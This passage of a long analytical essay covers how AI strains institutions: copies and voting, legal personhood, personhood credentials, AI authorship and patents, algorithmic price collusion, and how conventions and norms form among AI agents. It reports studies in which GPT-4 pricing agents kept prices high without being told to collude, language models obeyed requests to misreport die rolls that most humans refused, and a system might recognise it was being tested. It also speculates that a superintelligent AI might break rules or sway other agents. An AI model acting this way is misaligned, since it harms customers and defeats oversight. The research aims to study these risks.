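| All copies share one vote | None | Copies that have lived apart for years each get a millionth of a vote |
| New copies wait 18 years | Delayed | A million copies made today would all vote in the same year |
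| A licence to make a copy | Limited | Somebody has to inspect the world's computers |
| AI systems get a fixed share of seats | None | People have to agree on the share, and a small one can still decide a close vote |

If copies of an AI shared one vote, the owner of a million copies could exploit the rule by altering each one slightly and claiming that they were a million different minds. A court would then need some way to decide how different copies must be to count as separate minds. Shulman and Bostrom's problem therefore remains even for people who are sure that AI systems deserve moral consideration, because equal treatment requires a way to count minds.

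Many other rules rely on each person having only one body. A jury has twelve people partly because they may disagree, and twelve copies of one person would add little useful disagreement. Prison works because no copy of the offender remains free. A shop's limit of two tickets per customer and a council's limit of three minutes per speaker work only if one person cannot become a thousand. These rules would probably fail before elections did, because AI agents don't need legal recognition to act as customers, and anyone with enough of them can already send a thousand to a website.

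### Personhood in parts

Legislators have mostly refused to grant AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but the European Commission never proposed a law to create them.

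A statute that denies AI legal personhood cannot stop it from acting through a legal person such as a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American states' rules would let people set up a company, hand its decisions to software and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Since 2021, Wyoming has deliberately allowed part of this arrangement by letting certain companies declare that an algorithm manages them.

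*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, often to solve a practical problem. It argues that a society can grant these separately, and that asking whether an AI system really is a person is the wrong place to start. An AI agent that makes contracts might need assets that a court could seize if it broke one, but it would not need a vote or the right to marry. Ships already have a status of this kind, which does not depend on whether they have feelings. If a foreign ship damages a harbour and nobody can find the owner, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the repairs.

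On this view, giving something a personality can also be a problem. A company might design a chatbot to seem like a friend so that lonely users will keep paying for it. Leibo and colleagues would want to restrict such designs but still create a legal "person" where someone must answer for what an agent does.

This would let a legislature act before philosophers agree about consciousness, which may take a long time. But the parts of the bundle are hard to separate. An agent that can own property and make contracts can hire lobbyists, so those rights may also bring political influence. The comparison with ships is attractive because a court can hold a ship in port, but that penalty is weaker against an agent that can copy itself. The agent could keep its money in one copy and take risks with another, much as some businesses do with subsidiaries.

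A deeper objection is that the pragmatic view gives humans little protection. If personhood is whatever set of rights and obligations a society finds useful, then a society that no longer needed human workers or soldiers might find it more useful to give people fewer rights. Defenders of human rights usually say that people have those rights whether or not anyone finds it convenient. A pragmatist could reply that rights on paper have never protected people whom nobody would defend, but that is a reason to worry about both views.

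### Proof of being human

If AI systems have no vote but can pose as people online, institutions need some way to count humans. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government, would check people in person and give each person one digital credential. The holder could then prove to a website that she was human without revealing her identity, and two websites could not combine their records to find out that they had the same user. A website could still limit each credential to one account.

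The proposal relies on two things that AI has not changed. Software cannot appear in person at an office, and good cryptography is thought to be very hard to break. A superintelligent AI might find a way around the cryptography or bribe a clerk at the office. People who need money may also sell their credentials, as some already have with digital identities from World, a project that scans people's irises.

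A credential also proves only that a human once enrolled, not who is making the decisions now. Suppose ten million voters each ask the same AI system whom to support and follow its advice. Election officials would correctly count ten million separate people, but one system would have decided all their votes. No statute about personhood applies to that case. The secret ballot keeps a landlord from watching how a voter votes, but it does not protect her from the influence of an adviser she trusts.

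### Authors and inventors

US copyright law has so far continued to require a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, reasoning that many parts of the copyright statute make sense only if an author is human. For example, the statute bases the length of a copyright on the author's lifespan and allows the author's widow to inherit it. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

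Thaler had disclaimed any creative role, so his case left open how much a person has to contribute. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing prompts is not enough with present technology, because the user does not control what the system does with them. Someone who selects, arranges or reworks the results can own the copyright in that contribution. By contrast, a Beijing court in 2023 gave copyright in an AI-generated image to the man who had chosen its prompts and settings. Under a 1988 British law, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the necessary arrangements, even if that person created none of it.

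Thaler also applied for patents naming an AI system as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The American courts and the British Supreme Court ruled against him, while South Africa, which does not examine applications in depth, granted him a patent. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its earlier guidance and told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A human must still have formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

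Rules that require a human author or inventor are hard to enforce. Thaler lost his copyright case because he disclosed that an AI had made the picture. An applicant who types one sentence, receives a finished design and puts her own name on the form will usually get her patent, and nobody will check who made the design unless a competitor sues. A rule that stops only honest applicants may stay in force for a long time while fewer and fewer of the people credited as authors have written anything.

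Much more capable AI would cause trouble for patents even if everyone were honest. An invention qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The law professor Ryan Abbott has argued that once ordinary practitioners use inventive machines, the test should take account of what would be obvious to those machines, and that eventually everything could be. Patent offices could then stop granting patents, or keep judging inventions by what would be obvious to an engineer working without AI, even though engineers no longer worked that way. Abolishing patents might do little harm if inventing had become cheap, since patents are meant to reward people for work they would not otherwise do. It would do more harm in medicine, where testing a drug on patients would still take years and cost a great deal.

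Rules about responsibility have held up better than rules about authorship, because courts can hold a company responsible without asking who had the idea. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a man who had bought a full-price ticket after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him.

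### High prices without an agreement

Competition law has more difficulty because it often depends on what people said to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Two petrol station owners who meet and fix a price violate it, but owners who watch each other's signs and both decide to keep prices high generally do not, because each has acted alone. The distinction did little harm while such silent cooperation was hard to keep up.

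Software can make it easier for sellers to keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two sellers each earn $100 a day when they compete and $150 when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $220 a day until the rival responds, and then both go back to earning $100. If the rival takes a week to notice, undercutting brings in an extra $490, which may tempt an owner who needs cash. If the rival's software detects the price cut within an hour, undercutting brings in about $3 extra and then loses the seller $50 a day, so neither seller has a reason to cut prices.

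Pricing programs can push prices above the competitive level without anyone intending it. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which separate programs, each learning by trial and error to raise its own profit, did this without communicating. Language models reached such prices faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. They were instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents charged more than competing firms would, and their written plans included concerns about starting a price war. Harmless-looking changes to the instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

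Simulated markets have few sellers and steady demand, which may make high prices easier to sustain than in real markets. But a study of German petrol stations suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only where both seemed to have adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from the pattern of price changes, which leaves some doubt.

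AI could also work against customers from two sides at once. *Institutional AI* describes research by Affonso (2026) in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit biases in customers' AI shopping agents, again without any agreement. Shopping agents without those biases would be a good defence, and a customer with a superintelligent one might do better than customers do today.

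The cases so far have mostly involved competitors who buy the same software, which is easier for a court to grasp. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using recent data of that kind. But a federal appeals court ruled the same year that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely because each had separately bought the same pricing software.

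Some states have therefore changed the law. Under a 2025 New York law, landlords who knowingly or recklessly let such software set their rents count as colluding, even if they have never spoken to each other. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry. It makes lawsuits easier to start and bans coercing a business into following an algorithm's recommended price. In these states, the meaning of "agreement" has begun to shift toward relying on a common adviser.

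Neither statute clearly applies to the agents in Fish's experiment if each seller runs its own and feeds it only public prices. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed making some pricing programs illegal because of how they behave, without requiring proof of an agreement. Investigators would feed a program a range of rival prices and see whether it punished price cuts and rewarded restraint. This is more practical than working out a manager's intentions, because a program can be run many times under slightly different conditions. The test would be harder to apply to a language model whose behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions, and harder still to apply to a system that could recognise it was being tested.

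## How norms form and change among AI agents and the people who use them

Two pricing programs can settle on a shared practice that nobody taught them, such as not undercutting each other. If AI agents come to do much of society's buying, negotiating and writing, their practices will matter as much as people's and may not resemble human norms. In experiments, agents form conventions easily, and a small group can sometimes overturn one. There is much less evidence that agents hold one another to norms that require a sacrifice. Many people also become less honest when an agent acts for them.

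### How agents agree without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game, a coordination game used to study how conventions begin. Each group had 24 agents running the same model. Two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five meetings. Nobody told it that it belonged to a group, and there was no reward for agreement across the group.

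Matches were rare at first. But agents tended to keep a letter that had just worked and to switch after a failure, so a letter that got slightly ahead came up more often and produced more matches. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, though all were equally good. This happened even with models whose first choices showed no measurable preference. The cause is easiest to see in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. If it chose M while its partner chose Q, then switched to Q while its next partner chose M, it went back to M 85 per cent of the time. If it started with Q and the same mismatches happened in reverse,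 it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time, and M's lead grew with further meetings.

Testing one of these agents alone, before it had played, would have revealed no bias. A bias towards one letter is harmless, but a group of agents screening job applications might drift in the same way towards favouring one kind of applicant. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents in groups as well as individually.

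### Whether the agents had read about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the agents were repeating what they had learned about such games from their training text. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the same choice, though fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last word that matched, which builds in some of the agreement.

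In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains how two agents agree, but not how a whole group does. If every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, the group would stay divided. The researchers also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population. The models always answered one player, so they were probably not reciting research on how populations converge.

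The reply is convincing about the collective bias, because no textbook explains why M should beat Q. It is less convincing about agreement itself, since a model trained on the advice to "repeat what works" may need little else to reach agreement. The origin of the behaviour hardly matters for predicting what real agents will do, because agents that learned to coordinate from a textbook still coordinate. The origin matters more if researchers use the agents as stand-ins for people, or expect the same behaviour in situations that no training text describes.

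### How a few can overturn a convention

Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) ran a similar game with people. Ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people first agreed on a name for a face in a photograph. The researchers then added participants who had secretly agreed to always use a different name. The groups kept the old name unless these committed members made up about a quarter of the group or more.

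Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups of agents that had already settled on one of two letters and introduced agents committed to the other letter. The committed share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A letter that a model's groups tended to favour was harder to displace. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

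A simplified game shows how the threshold can vary so much. In a very large group, committed members always use the new name, while ordinary members remember their last five partners and use it only if enough of them did.

| Partners out of five who must have used the new name | Committed share needed to convert everyone |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3% |
| 3 | about 17% |
| 4 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 80% |

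If members need three partners out of five to use the new name before they switch, a committed 15 per cent raises the name's share to about 20 per cent, where it stalls. At 20 per cent committed, each wave of converts produces a larger one until everybody has switched. Small differences in how readily members switch therefore have a large effect on the threshold. Llama 3.1's tendency to return to M more readily than to Q is one such difference.

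The human threshold isn't fixed either. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that Andreoni and colleagues (2021) could predict a human group's tipping point from its measurable features. The human and AI figures are also hard to compare because each AI group consisted of copies of one model, so a quirk that made one agent easy to convert affected them all. A group that mixed several models might be more stable, as a group of different people presumably is.

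In small groups, chance partly determines whether a committed minority succeeds. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested populations of 100 to 10,000 agents and found that the outcome became more predictable as they grew. The threshold for success approached the value predicted by a mean-field model, which replaces individual encounters with averages, as the simplified game above does. Someone who had measured how a model's agents respond to their partners could therefore estimate how many committed agents they would need to add to a large population to succeed. This would be much harder for a human society, because people differ more and cannot be copied for testing.

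Large groups can also fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which each agent sees its peers' opinions and tends to join the majority. If *m* is the majority's lead (0.2 when opinion is split 60 to 40), an agent adopts the majority view with probability ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1], where *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Agreement lasts only if *β* is above 1. If all agents update together, a 60 per cent majority grows to 69 and then 82 per cent when *β* is 2, but shrinks to 58 and then 56 per cent when *β* is 0.8.

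For Llama 3 70B, the pull fell below that level in groups of more than about 50, apparently because the model could no longer detect a slight majority in a long list of opinions. More capable models still agreed in groups of about 1,000, the largest tested. Better models may therefore be able to sustain conventions across much larger populations, including ones that the models' users would dislike.

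### What agents did on their own social network

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities. It became popular in early 2026 and let researchers look for norms outside a laboratory game, but they disagree about what they found.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. An AI judge found at least one clear, recurring pattern in the posts of 130 of them. In February, automated posts for trading a digital token flooded the site and made up 96 per cent of all posts on one day. In communities devoted to other subjects, 886 posts discussed the flood, and 305 of those complained about it. Feng and colleagues count these complaints as enforcement of a norm. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly found that agents were more likely to rebuke a post if it gave risky instructions.

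Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote. When one agent responded to another, the other responded back only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. More than nine in ten agents that started a thread never commented in it.

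The two teams mostly disagree about what counts as enforcement. On a human forum, a complaint can work because the offender remembers it, cares about his reputation or fears that a moderator will ban him. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's agents kept no memory from one session to the next, and almost 93 per cent of the agents that had acted at least five times had stopped acting by the end of the study. The complaints in Feng's study show that agents can recognise unwelcome behaviour and object to it, but not that the objections changed what the offenders did.

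Moltbook's own rules had clearer effects. Agents fetched a file of instructions from the site every half hour, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the rules. When the site limited what newcomers could do, their average activity on the first day fell by 88 per cent. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step in their instructions, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent after upvoting became such a step. Telling agents to prioritise answering replies to their own posts made no visible difference in the four days the researchers could observe.

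People were behind some of the agents' apparent behaviour on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with the right access key could post as an agent. Several screenshots that seemed to show agents becoming conscious either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never appeared on the site. Nobody knows what share of the activity people directed.

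People also wrote the instructions that genuine agents followed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the rules for one test agent, which include "When in doubt, do not act" and a ban on following instructions in other agents' posts. An observer who saw this agent decline a suspicious request might mistake its owner's rule for a community norm.

Imitation of training text is harder to rule out. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents drift from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour in their training data. In another simulated society, in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, chatbots engaged most with chatbots like themselves, although nobody had told them to. The researchers attribute this to the human writing the models learned from. Complaints about spam are also common in that writing,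 so an agent could produce one without expecting it to have any effect.

### What delegation does to honesty

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested how delegating a task to a machine affects the person delegating it. In their main experiments, participants earned more money when higher die rolls were reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

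| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | about 95% |
| By a machine following rules they wrote, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3" | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on example reports that they chose | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12 to 16% |

People became less honest as the instructions they gave became vaguer, and the pattern was similar when they could choose whether to delegate. A person who writes "if the die shows 3, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie, whereas moving a dial towards profit produces the same lie without stating it. The dial may also have encouraged some dishonesty by offering tempting settings between the two extremes.

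In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They did not always ask the model to cheat more often than the human. When they asked for complete dishonesty, most human agents refused, but the models usually complied. A warning that specifically forbade misreporting reduced compliance more than general appeals to ethics did, but rarely ended it.

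Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the experiments are good evidence that the form of delegation caused the difference. They involved small sums, strangers and a single session, so they can't show whether people who delegate every day would become less honest in general, which Han and colleagues list as an open question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often.

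A tax adviser who won't file a false return restrains a client who has no scruples, much as soldiers who refuse to fire restrain a ruler. Honesty in business depends partly on such refusals by employees and professionals. If compliant AI agents replace these people, cheating could increase even if nobody's values change. Companies that build agents could restore some restraint by training the agents to refuse dishonest requests.

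### Words, manners and taking turns

AI seems to have changed how some people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and later added podcasts. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common soon after its release. Some speakers may have read out scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked at unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They too found a rise in words that AI uses unusually often, but no clear trend in synonyms for those words.

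These studies can show that vocabulary changed at the right time for chatbots to be the cause, but not which speakers used a chatbot or whether they picked up the words from other people. Word choice is also among the easiest conventions to adopt, since nobody gives up anything by saying "delve". Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. The talks illustrate this, because the models learned the words from people and returned them in different proportions.

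Manners are closer to a social norm. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people chat with or without replies suggested by AI. People who used the suggestions wrote in a more positive tone, and their partners rated them as more cooperative. But people rated a partner as less cooperative if they suspected that partner of using suggested replies. If everyone assumes that an AI wrote the kind words in a message, those words may lose their value as a signal, as the job application letter did.

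Automation can also remove opportunities for people to practise reciprocity. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles that could get in each other's way. Without automation, many pairs learned to take turns giving way. Automatic braking made people more willing to yield, but automatic steering let them avoid a crash without yielding, and turn-taking did not develop, even after the researchers switched the automatic steering off. This is good evidence of a short-term effect between strangers, but years of driving beside self-steering cars might affect people differently.

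Machines can also make cooperation easier. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped a network of people coordinate, presumably by disrupting poor arrangements. In theoretical models, a small share of agents that always cooperate can sustain cooperation among people. These models usually assume that the agents act independently. A company that owned all the agents could use them as a committed minority to promote whatever convention suited it.

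Chatbots may influence norms more directly by judging behaviour. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports that about 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages ask for personal advice or help with decisions about other people. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend was wrong to refuse a favour may treat that friend differently after reading the answer. Many users will get such advice from the same few models.

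There is little direct evidence about the heaviest users. People have long applied rules of politeness to computers, even when they know they are dealing with machines. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may also expect an AI partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. It is unknown whether habits formed over years with an assistant that never takes offence would carry over to colleagues and relatives. Surveys alone could not settle this, because impatient people may also be more likely to prefer machines. A convincing study would have to randomly assign people to different amounts or styles of AI use and then observe how they treated one another, preferably for months.

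### Human norms or only their wording

An optimist could argue that agents trained on human text inherit human norms. Models can already estimate how most people would judge an act, and they are usually polite without any threat of punishment. That might make them more reliable than people who behave well only when watched. A society of such agents could keep human norms without the gossip, shame and fines that people use to enforce them.

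However, the norms would then reflect the models' training and would not adjust as human norms do. When circumstances change, people test a rule, see who objects and gradually revise what they expect of each other. Agents with inherited norms would follow the old rule until a company retrained them or somebody changed their instructions. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues also show how easily instructions can override inherited honesty.

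Agents may instead reproduce the outward form of norms without the sanctions and expectations about other people that sustain norms in Bicchieri's account. The naming game didn't test this, because agents gave up nothing by matching their partners. Each agent also believed it had only one partner, so it could hardly have had expectations about a group. Moltbook's agents had some of the vocabulary of disapproval but few ways to give a rebuke consequences.

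Games with a conflict of interest are a better test. People often cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours, because they can reward or punish each other later. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* found that fixed neighbours were not enough to keep language models cooperating.

For agents left to deal with one another, the evidence so far favours the second reading, apart from simple conventions. But that evidence partly reflects how people set these agents up. An agent with a lasting identity, a long memory and money to lose might respond to disapproval much as a shopkeeper does. Researchers could test this by giving agents deposits, letting them fine one another for breaking a rule that is costly to follow, and then secretly ending the fines. Agents that cared only about the money should start breaking the rule once they realised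 they could no longer be fined, while agents that had merely learned to recite the rule might break it from the beginning.

A superintelligent AI would presumably understand both the rule and the expectations behind it, so the failures of Moltbook's agents are weak evidence of what it could do. It might still break the rule if others' disapproval would not harm it, or if it could persuade enough agents to stop disapproving.
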